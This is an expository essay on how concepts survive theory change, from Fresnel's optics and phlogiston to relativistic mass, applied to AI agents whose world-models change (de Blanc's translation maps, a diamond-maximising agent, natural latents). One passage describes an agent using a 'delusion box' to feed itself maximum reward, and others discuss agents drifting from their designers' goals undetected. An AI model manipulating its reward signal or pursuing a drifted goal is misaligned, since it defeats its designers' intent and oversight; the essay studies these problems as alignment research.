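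$$\frac{\tan(i-r)}{\tan(i+r)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}.$$

The formula with tangents applies to light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, and the formula with sines to light that vibrates at right angles to that plane. Two similar equations give the amplitude of the light that enters the glass.

The same four equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which light is an oscillation of electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell still believed in an ether, but later physicists dropped it and kept his field equations. The quantity Fresnel had interpreted as the motion of ether particles became the strength of an electric field. Intensity is proportional to the square of amplitude, so both theories imply that ordinary glass, when light strikes it at 45 degrees, reflects about 0.85 percent of the light that vibrates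 in the plane of the rays and about 9.2 percent of the light that vibrates across it. At about 56 degrees, $i$ and $r$ add up to 90 degrees and the fraction given by the tangent formula falls to zero, so all the reflected light vibrates across the plane.

The two theories therefore share the dependence of the amplitudes on the angles and on the direction of vibration, and the link between amplitude and brightness. They disagree about what is vibrating and why the equations hold. John Worrall argued in 1989 that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. His position, *structural realism*, holds that we should believe a successful theory's claims about relations and be much less confident in its claims about the things related. Stemeroff (2022) describes Worrall as wanting the best of both worlds. Structural realism can explain why false theories succeed while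 accepting that science has discarded many of their central entities.

Stemeroff also reports the philosopher Stathis Psillos's objection that scientists may keep old equations merely because they are useful. That could explain why physicists still use Fresnel's tangents, but not why glass reflects the fraction of light that those tangents give. A more serious difficulty is that we cannot predict anything from the equations alone. We also need to know that $i$ and $r$ are angles and that the square of the amplitude is a brightness. Without even that much interpretation, as the mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928, we learn almost nothing about the world from a claim about structure.

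Saatsi (2005) therefore thinks that the properties that produced Fresnel's success survived, and that very different underlying things can have them. For example, a displacement of the ether and an electric field can both vibrate at right angles to the direction the light travels, and both can carry energy in proportion to the square of their amplitude. On this reading, Fresnel was right about some of light's properties as well as its equations.

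The Fresnel case is unusually tidy, as Worrall admitted, because the equations survived without any change. Phlogiston theory had no comparable equations, but Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that it too described part of the world's causal structure correctly. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, likewise find substantial continuities between its classification and that of the oxygen theory. One can see the pattern by matching the explanations that each theory gave:

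| Observation | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Wood burns | The wood releases phlogiston | The wood takes up oxygen |
| A fire in a closed vessel goes out | The air can absorb no more phlogiston | Too little oxygen remains |
| A heated metal turns into a calx | The metal releases phlogiston | The metal takes up oxygen |
| Charcoal turns a calx back into metal | The charcoal supplies phlogiston | The charcoal removes oxygen |

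Someone who replaced "releases phlogiston" with "takes up oxygen" throughout would get all four cases right, but the replacement fails when the materials are weighed. If 100 grams of mercury turn completely into calx, the calx weighs 108 grams, although according to phlogiston theory the metal has lost something. A translation can therefore preserve the pattern of changes and still get a measurable quantity wrong.

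### Momentum at low speed

Usually the old equations survive only as approximations. Relativity gives the momentum of a body with rest mass $m$ and speed $v$ as

$$p=\frac{mv}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}=mv\left(1+\frac{v^2}{2c^2}+\frac{3v^4}{8c^4}+\dots\right).$$

When $v$ is small compared with $c$, the terms after the 1 in the brackets are tiny, which leaves Newton's formula $p=mv$. At one tenth of the speed of light, $v^2/c^2$ is 0.01 and the brackets come to about 1.005, so Newton's momentum is about 0.5 percent too low. An electron accelerated through about 2,600 volts reaches this speed. At one hundredth of the speed of light, the error is 0.005 percent.

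Relativity implies that $p=mv$ is accurate to within about half a percent for bodies moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light, $c$, though it is not exactly true for any moving body. Someone who accepts relativity can therefore recover Newton's predictions and also estimate their error, which they could not do from Newton's theory alone. Letting $c$ become infinite would remove the error, but Feyerabend pointed out that this assumes something false about light.

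Some physicists and philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the agreement. *Various representations of the quantity Newton called inertial mass* (2012) reports the physicist Lev Okun's view that the two theories are commensurate because rest mass becomes the same as Newton's mass at very low speeds. Rivadulla also argues against Kuhn and Feyerabend's claim that "mass" changed its reference, in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*.

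But close agreement over a limited range cannot establish this by itself. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, compares the straight line $y=x$ with the curve $y=\sin x$. At $x=0.1$, they differ by less than 0.2 percent. At $x=3$, the line is at 3 and the curve is at about 0.14.

Mass behaves in a similar way. *Origins of Mass* (2012) calls the conservation of mass Newton's "zeroth law", because Newton relied on it without stating it. A Newtonian could spend years colliding slow metal balls and find no exception. But an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, can meet almost at rest and turn into two particles of light, which have no rest mass. Newton's theory gives the momentum of the electron and positron almost exactly, yet its conservation of mass fails completely.

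Norton thinks a word can still refer to the same thing after a theory is replaced, if no other possible referent is close to it. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5, we infer that it contains ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2. He calls a set of possible referents *sparse* if they are well separated, like the whole numbers of coins, and *dense* if each has others arbitrarily close to it. In a sparse set, a description with small errors still picks out the right referent.

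Temperature fits this account well. In the older theory of heat, a body at a fixed temperature has a fixed energy, while in statistical physics its energy fluctuates. For an ideal gas of 100 atoms, the typical fluctuation is about 8 percent of the average energy, but for $10^{22}$ atoms it is less than one part in a hundred billion. In both theories, temperature determines whether two bodies in contact will stay as they are, and no other quantity is a serious candidate for that role.

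Norton applies the same reasoning to the mass of the moon, but it is less convincing there. Relativity gives the moon both a rest mass and a relativistic mass, which are almost equal at its speed around the sun. Newton's followers could not have measured the difference between the two, and each fits some of what they believed about mass.

### Questions that the new theory drops

A new theory may also fail to answer questions that the old one answered, which philosophers call *Kuhn loss*. Phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contain phlogiston, which gives them their metallic properties. Lavoisier treated the metals as separate elements and had no comparable explanation. Physicists found one in the twentieth century, in electrons that move freely through all metals. Similarly, Newton did not explain why bodies attract each other. According to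 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that scientists came to regard this question as illegitimate once they accepted Newton's theory, and that general relativity later answered it.

Scientists are sometimes right to drop a question when they replace a theory. Johannes Kepler asked why there were exactly six planets, and answered that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between their orbits. Astronomers have since found more planets and no longer expect their number to follow from geometry.

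When a successor theory doesn't answer a question the old theory answered, a judge cannot tell from that alone whether the successor is incomplete or the question rested on a mistake. It helps to separate the old explanation from the facts it explained. Metals are shiny and conduct electricity whether or not they contain phlogiston, so a successor that can no longer predict this has lost real predictive power. If it predicts all the same facts and rejects only the explanation, the judge has much less reason to object.

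### Judging from the earlier side

Field, Kitcher and Worrall all knew which theory had won. Field needed relativity to distinguish the two masses, and Kitcher needed modern chemistry to decide which of Priestley's statements were about something real. In a later paper, *Genes* (1982), Kitcher says that scientists come to understand better what they have been talking about, and so see more clearly why what they said was true. He is describing people looking back, whereas someone judging a successor is in the position of Priestley reading Lavoisier, or of a Newtonian reading Einstein for the first time.

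The approximation is the easiest thing for someone who holds the old theory to check. A Newtonian given the new formula for momentum can put in small speeds and recover the old one, then use fast electrons to test the speeds at which the two differ. The Newtonian could not have derived the new formula from the old one, because $mv$ does not show which terms are missing. A follower of Fresnel could have recognised Fresnel's equations in Maxwell's theory, since they concern angles and brightness, which both sides measure. Priestley and Lavoisier could test the same vessel of gas.

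It is much harder to know which of the successor's concepts replaces one's own. Before relativity, there seemed to be no close rivals for what "mass" referred to, so a Newtonian who applied Norton's test would have concluded that the word's reference was safe. Only people who had already learned the new theory could see the rivals.

A judge may also misread the successor theory in the way Kuhn first misread Aristotle. As a student, Kuhn found parts of Aristotle's physics absurd, until he realised that the word he had read as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change. Historians call reading present-day meanings into old texts Whiggish. The judge would make the reverse mistake, reading old meanings into a new theory and concluding that the theory is confused.

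These histories also mostly concern successors that turned out to be better, though that was not obvious to everyone at the time. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, even Kitcher, who thinks the evidence eventually decided against phlogiston, grants that neither theory clearly fitted the facts better at first. The winning theory was also wrong about some things. A chemist who graded Priestley by Lavoisier's standards in 1790 would have marked phlogiston as imaginary and caloric as real, but later physicists discarded caloric too. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, argues that realists gain little by showing that old terms referred, because a theory can refer to real things and still be badly wrong about them.

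The choice of a replacement concept matters most when someone has to act on it. Suppose a Newtonian has promised to keep the total mass inside a sealed, mirrored box constant, and an electron and a positron in the box turn into light. The sum of the rest masses falls, while the sum of the relativistic masses stays the same. The new theory predicts both results exactly, but it doesn't settle whether the promise was broken, because that depends on which quantity replaces the Newtonian's "mass".

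## Goals that lose their meaning when the world-model changes

The Newtonian's promise about the mirrored box is a goal stated in terms of a theory that the Newtonian no longer believes. An artificial agent that learns can end up in the same position. According to Pärnpuu, de Blanc was the first to define the problem for such agents. In de Blanc's account, an agent's goal is a utility function on the states of its ontology, and to plan, the agent has to compare the states that its actions might lead to. If it comes to believe a different ontology, it expects its actions to lead to states of the new ontology, for which the old function has no values. The agent therefore cannot plan towards its goal until it has translated the goal into the new ontology.

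When a goal loses its meaning because the world-model has changed, the agent or its designer has to choose how to translate the goal into the new model. The new model contains only states, transitions and observations, so it does not include a translation. This does not mean that the goal was mistaken or that the agent has lost it.

An agent that never changes its ontology would avoid the problem, but de Blanc points out that it would not be very powerful. Programmers could also write a new utility function by hand after each change. This works if they understand the new ontology, but they may not understand one the agent has learned from experience.

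A missing value is easy to notice in a utility function stored as a table, but a neural network trained to score states returns a number for any input, however unfamiliar. *GIFT* (2026), which concerns robots that learn their goals from people, gives the example of a network trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush. The network may assign arbitrary values to states that contain modelling clay, even if the clay plays the same role in the task as the paintbrush.

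### A map from the new states to the old

De Blanc's solution is a translation map, φ, from the states of the new ontology to those of the old one. To value a new state, the agent finds the old state it corresponds to and looks up the old utility. A map in the other direction would show where each old state had gone, but it might leave some new states without a value. Since a new state may not match any single old one, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages the old utilities using those probabilities:

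$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

De Blanc wants φ to be as close as possible to a relabelling. If the two ontologies differ only in their labels, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly the same, φ should come close to this. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new, which need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate its present state into the old ontology, predict there what moving right will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction and for every action. Each model should also predict the right observations for states translated from the other.

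De Blanc looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search starts from random maps and makes small improvements until no small change helps. The search ended at several pairs of maps depending on where it started, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result.

### Five squares where there used to be four

The agent in de Blanc's corridor can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The best map that de Blanc found from the five squares to the original four gives these probabilities:

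| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old squares a new square corresponds to. The new end squares match the old end squares, and the new middle square corresponds almost equally to the old second and third squares.

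The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, and the map changes its utilities from 0, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent walks to the new right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer. The only alternative he can imagine, which is somewhat implausible, is that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

That goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third square, with utilities 0, 0, 1, 0. The same map gives 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0, so the agent now prefers the fourth of five squares and values the middle one about half as much.

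This may not be right. The old third square was third from the left and also second from the right, and no square in a corridor of five is both. The map gives more weight to the second description, probably because de Blanc's criterion compares the models one move at a time, and a single move to the right from the new fourth square brings the right end into view. But if someone wanted the agent in the third square because there was a charging point two steps from the left-hand wall, the agent should now go to the middle square. If it was supposed to wait beside the right-hand exit, it should go to the fourth. The old utility function contains neither reason, and nobody had to choose between them while everyone believed there were four squares.

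The 0.496 is also hard to interpret as the probability that the middle square is really the old third square. There never were four squares, so there is no such fact for the agent to discover.

The choice between the two squares makes little difference in this corridor, because the agent has to move at every step unless it is at an end. It can be in either square at most every other step, and it achieves this for both by stepping back and forth between them. But if it could stand still anywhere, the translated goal would keep it in the fourth square permanently, which would be useless to a programmer who meant the middle one.

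The fit is also poorer in the middle than de Blanc suggests. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but an agent in the new middle square comes back to the middle with a probability of only 0.276. If the agent uses the old model to predict the result of moving right from there, it gives the correct square a probability of about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. A designer could at least treat such a bad fit as a sign that goals about that part of the world need a human decision.

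De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and several maps may fit equally well.

### An agent that wants diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a reference site on AI safety, asks how to write a program that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. The article uses this goal because the amount of diamond seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It assumes the program has unlimited computing power, but the programmers still may not know what carbon is ultimately made of or, if they do, how to find it in the agent's world-model.

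The second difficulty already arises for AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. The programmers can interpret the outputs of these programs, which are predictions of what the agent's camera will show. But no general rule exists for identifying what represents diamonds inside an arbitrary program that predicts the camera's images well.

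Suppose the programmers therefore restrict the agent to a kind of world-model they understand. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so every universe the agent can imagine consists of indivisible atoms, each with a type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can measure how much diamond any of these universes contains, but the real universe is not among them. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest explanation the agent can consider is that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. It isn't obvious what it would do, but there is little reason to expect it to make any.

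This agent's goal stays well defined for every state it believes in, so it never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, but it stops doing what its programmers wanted. Arbital points out that an agent that gives zero probability to all universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that considers all such universes equally good. A judge could not tell from behaviour alone whether an agent refuses to believe in quarks or doesn't care what happens to things made of them.

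A commenter on the article objects that the problem arises only because of the example, since nobody would give a real system a goal by writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. If the agent had learned what "diamond" means from experience, it could use the same learning process to find diamonds after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to treating hand-written goals as typical, since people could still recognise diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus.

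But learning from past examples does not settle the cases they leave open. An atom of carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Natural diamonds contain practically none of it, so an agent could study every diamond ever mined without learning whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond. Arbital compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know that their minds have some of the same parts as ours. More facts about chimpanzees will not answer that question, because the answer depends partly on what we value.

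The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to find them in its new world-model. If its old definition of a programmer mentioned indivisible carbon atoms, it would face the same problem again.

### Rescuing what the goal was about

When people learn what something they value is made of, they usually go on valuing it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends doing this by default. In its example, people who value warmth in the outside world for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains only particles and no heat, or they could decide that warm things are as warm as ever and value the motion. Under the rescue rule, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes over X's role in the utility function unless there is a reason against it.

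In effect, applying the rule means working out what the old term tracked. Heat is an easy case because the new world-model contains only one serious candidate. It would be harder if people had always valued the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of a chilli pepper as one thing, because they would have to decide whether to value both separately or only one of them.

A false theory can also become part of the goal. Suppose these people had accepted Lavoisier's theory and decided that they valued caloric, the weightless fluid he believed heat to be. If they looked for whatever in modern physics most resembles a weightless fluid, they might end up valuing electricity. Arbital suggests that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before hearing of caloric, and attach those to the motion of particles. De Blanc's method could not do this, because it compares only the structure of the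 two models and does not record which parts of the old one people cared about.

Going back also has risks. Christian beliefs about souls helped produce the movement against slavery, and people who have since given up those beliefs still want to keep the conclusion that slavery is wrong. Arbital leaves open how much of a person's explicit moral theory one should try to keep.

The article explicitly presents the rule as a moral recommendation, not a fact about the world. Physicists can show that heat is the motion of particles, but not that anyone should want it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and one that cares about the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither has any reason, by its own standards, to become the other.

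The rule helps with the Newtonian's box because it directs attention to the purpose of the promise. If the purpose was to keep the box from getting lighter, the quantity to hold constant is relativistic mass, and the promise is intact. If the purpose was to preserve the matter inside, the promise is broken.

Sometimes a goal is about something that does not exist, so nothing in an accurate world-model corresponds to it. Pärnpuu imagines a system told to find its owner's sister when the owner has no sister. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI system could learn what people value, raises the question of what the system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

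### Goals about observations

De Blanc's argument assumes that utilities belong to states. One could instead define the goal on the agent's observations, which do not change when its ontology does. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward that arrives as part of its input. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

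Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this worry precise in an argument that Hibbard (2011) sets out in *Model-based Utility Functions*. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others it chooses. The agent can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whereas it earns a lower average reward, $r$, without the box. If $p$ is the agent's probability that the box exists, then using the box is worth at least $p$, while not using it is worth at most $rp+(1-p)$. For $r=0.8$, using the box is better once $p$ exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can explore until it is that confident.

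One could score each sequence of observations by how much diamond the old world-model would infer from it. This goal never becomes undefined, but it makes the old model's mistakes permanent, so a fake that the old model would have classified as a diamond still counts as one.

Hibbard returns to utilities on states but lets the agent learn its world-model first. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he would avoid any delusion that made his beliefs about them less accurate. An agent could evaluate its model in the same way. Its designers cannot know what the model will look like, so they have to write specifications, such as a person's name and photographs, for the agent to match to something in the model. Hibbard concedes that a specification may match nothing,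 in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

*The Pointers Problem* explains why goals about observations would not satisfy people. They want others, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. Their values therefore depend on latent variables in their own world-models. An AI system that tries to help them may predict badly if it uses their world-model, but if it uses a better one, the things they value may have no counterpart in it.

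### Goals about events

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) questions another part of the premise, that utility is a function of complete descriptions of the world in terms of its basic physical constituents. On that view, any discovery about the basic constituents changes what the function applies to. Demski prefers a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns a probability and a desirability directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the vault". The agent can combine events using "and", "or" and "not", but no complete description of the world has to exist, and events about tables are as legitimate as events about quarks.

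The desirabilities must be consistent with one another. If events $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, then

$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

This framework is useful when a new ontology only adds detail. An agent that gives a desirability of 10 to "this is a diamond" can keep that event after learning about carbon-14. It just needs desirabilities for two more specific events, "this is an ordinary diamond" and "this is a carbon-14 diamond", whose average, weighted by probability, is 10. But the framework does not determine those two values. If the agent thinks 90 percent of diamonds are ordinary, it can value both kinds at 10, or ordinary ones at 11 and carbon-14 ones at 1, because 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.

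The framework is less helpful when the new ontology contradicts the old one. Once the agent is certain that there are no indivisible carbon atoms, every event involving them has probability zero and no longer affects its decisions. Whether it still wants diamonds then depends on whether its goal was defined in terms of diamonds or of arrangements of indivisible atoms. One reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that ontology is a real problem but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how its observations change the desirability of those events.

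### Whether a successor has kept its goal

A judge cannot tell whether a successor has kept its goal by checking whether the numbers that define it are the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish the form of a goal, such as a table of rewards, from its meaning, which they take to be a ranking of policies, or rules for choosing actions. Multiplying every utility by 7 and adding 3 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the goal is the same. Extra rewards may be harmless too. A marathon runner can add an intermediate goal of beating yesterday's time without changing the best way to train, as long as the penalty for slower days equals the reward for faster ones.

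Abel and Ho's criterion can also reveal differences that a judge would miss by watching the agent act optimally. In the corridor of five squares, compare the translated utilities 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 with the simpler 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Under both, stepping back and forth between the middle square and the fourth is optimal. The first set makes this policy worth an average of 0.748 per step, compared with 0.5 for stepping between the fourth square and the right end, while the second makes both policies worth 0.5. The two goals rank the policies differently, so by this criterion they are different goals.

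The criterion is harder to apply to agents with different world-models, because an agent's ranking of policies depends on what it expects as well as on what it wants. In the diamond vault example, a successor that knows about the tampered camera would reject a plan that looks good to the judge, even though both want to keep the diamond safe. To tell whether the successor has new knowledge or a new goal, the judge would need to know how the old goal ranks policies in the successor's world-model, which again requires a translation map. Abel and Ho therefore give the judge a way to compare candidate translations, but not to find the right one.

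The successor may also be unable to express the goal at all. Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 proof that rewards depending only on an agent's latest state cannot express every division of policies into good and bad. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms with a lamp in each, and its owner is content if it leaves both lamps on or both off. The robot's states record only the room it is in and what it has done to the lamp there. The total reward for on-on plus the total for off-off equals the total for on-off plus the total for off-on, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. A judge whose states record both lamps could easily write this goal down, but the robot would need a different ontology to have it.

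Now suppose that the judge is the one with the outdated ontology. The judge still believes the corridor has four squares, wants the agent in the third, and starts watching the agent's moves and observations after the agent has settled into a routine. An agent that steps back and forth between the middle and fourth squares of the real corridor never sees an end, so the judge takes it to be stepping between the second and third squares of four, which is as good as the old goal allows. An agent that steps between the real second and middle squares produces exactly the same record. It never enters the fourth square, so if its owner wanted it beside the right-hand exit, it has failed completely, and the judge cannot tell.

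## When translation between two world-models is guaranteed

The judge in the corridor had a concept, "the third square", that matched nothing definite in the better model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this cannot happen to some concepts. If the judge and the successor make the same predictions about two observables, and one of the judge's latent variables meets certain conditions, then the successor's latent variables must determine that variable. Most of these conditions concern the judge's own model, so the judge can check those without understanding the successor.

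### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose both sides assign the same probabilities to the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be readings from two places or two times. They may explain the readings with quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell require only that each side's latent variable, or set of them, accounts for the whole connection between the observables. They call this *mediation*. A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once one knows its value:

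$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

If a die is loaded in some unknown way, the first hundred rolls help predict the next hundred. They don't help someone who already knows the exact bias, so the bias mediates between the two sets of rolls.

The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that one can work out the latent variable from either observable alone. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because each patch shows the colour.

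A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Once one knows the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk provides almost no further information about the motion in a distant one.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

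The central theorem is that any latent variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant across them. Suppose the successor's $\Lambda$ mediates, and the judge can compute a variable $R$ as either $f_1(X_1)$ or $f_2(X_2)$, always with the same result. Given any value of $\Lambda$, the two observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, because if each could be 0 or 1, they would sometimes differ. So $R$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

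This argument also gives a method of translation. To find the value of $R$ in one of the successor's states, the judge takes any value of $X_1$ that the successor's model allows in that state and applies $f_1$ to it. Every allowed value gives the same answer. The judge must be able to run the successor's model forward from the state to a prediction, but does not have to interpret the state itself.

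Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The mediation error, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given $\Lambda$. The redundancy error, $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, is the most entropy that remains in $R$ after one sees a single observable. The theorem then becomes

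$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

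Carol's median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even if she knows that both batches came out mostly heads, 900 heads in the first make about 900 in the second more likely. The median can still be translated, because the theorem requires only redundancy, not mediation, on the judge's side.

### The guarantee and its converse

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator that the successor might use determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if the judge's latent variable mediates but is not redundant, the successor's mediator is not guaranteed to determine it. The successor may use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, which mediates trivially because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. It may also use $X_2$, for the same reason. A latent variable that is guaranteed to be a function of whatever the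 successor uses must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

The theorem assumes that the judge's latent variable mediates, and the converse does not show that it must. Without that assumption, the judge could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable but useless. Mediation ensures that the judge's concept captures everything the observables redundantly share. If both sides use natural latents, each side's latent variable is therefore a function of the other's.

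For example, let $C$ be the result of a fair coin flip, and let $X_1$ consist of $C$ and a private fair bit $A$, while $X_2$ consists of $C$ and another private bit $B$. $C$ is a natural latent, since each observable contains it and nothing else connects them. Suppose the successor's latent variable is "$C$ together with $A$". This variable also mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and it determines $C$, so the judge can recover $C$, its own concept, from the successor's. But $C$ leaves 1 bit of the successor's latent variable unknown, the value of $A$.

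The guarantee therefore covers translation in only one direction, from the successor's states to the judge's concept. The judge needs this direction to get answers to its own questions. But the judge doesn't learn everything the successor knows this way, and the successor could base a decision on $A$.

In a second example, each observable is a copy of $C$ that chance flips with a probability of 0.1, independently of the other. $C$ still mediates exactly, but neither observable now reveals it for certain. If the successor uses $X_1$ as its latent variable, the uncertainty that remains about $C$ is

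$$-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.469\text{ bits}.$$

The guarantee fails even though the successor predicts the observables exactly as well as the judge does. The successor lacks the information needed for translation, so a better method of reading it would not help.

More evidence on each side would help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each, rather than as 1,000 separate observables, because the error bound grows with the number of observables. Similarly, for the noisy bit, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each contain nine noisy copies of $C$, either group leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about $C$, and any mediator leaves less than 0.01 bits. A judge can most safely count on concepts that leave many independent traces.

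*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how a researcher might use these results on a neural network. The researcher models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and the network predicts them equally well by some unknown method. If the researcher finds activations that approximately mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher can instead estimate the activations from either hundred alone, the bias must determine them, though they may encode only part of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations that meet both conditions carry approximately the same information as the bias.

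### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that shared value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects this condition to three older measures of what two variables have in common. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured the most information that one can extract with certainty from either variable alone. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. In 1975, Wyner measured the information in the simplest latent variable that mediates between them. Gács and Körner's measure is never larger than the mutual information, which is never larger than Wyner's. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

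| | Extractable from either (Gács–Körner) | Mutual information | Simplest mediator (Wyner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit plus private bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two copies, each flipped with probability 0.1 | 0 bits | 0.320 bits | 0.742 bits |

The result is zero because every combination of the two noisy readings is possible, so no informative rule applied to one reading is certain to agree with a rule applied to the other. Very little noise is enough to produce this result. If two bits are identical except that a fresh coin flip replaces one of them 1 percent of the time, their mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the amount one can extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to zero.

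Exact natural latents are therefore rare, so in practice it matters how small the errors can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates this for observables that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. It uses a more lenient redundancy error, which counts only what one observable adds about the latent variable once the other is known. If the latent variable mediates exactly, at least one of its two redundancy errors is no smaller than $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits. This bound is 0.46 bits for a correlation of 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the observables become more alike, but drops to zero if they are identical. Tolerating some mediation error lowers the redundancy error, but when the observables are almost identical, the larger of the mediation and redundancy errors is still at least about a fifth of a bit.

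The bias of a die shows the same effect. No matter how many rolls have been seen, doubling the number halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds about half a bit of information. So the exact bias never becomes a natural latent, although Wentworth and Lorell use it as an intuitive example of an approximate one.

The half bit always concerns the finest detail that the data can settle, so it matters less than it may seem. After a million rolls, that detail is roughly the fourth decimal place of the bias. A judge who asks a coarse question, as Carol did, gets a much smaller redundancy error, but the answer no longer explains everything the two runs have in common. Nobody knows whether a concept that the observables determine can always do about as well as one that includes some randomness, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered $500 for an answer.

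### What the two sides have to agree on

A judge often considers a successor because it predicts better, which means the two disagree about some observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that even a small disagreement can do great harm to translation between them, at least if one measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

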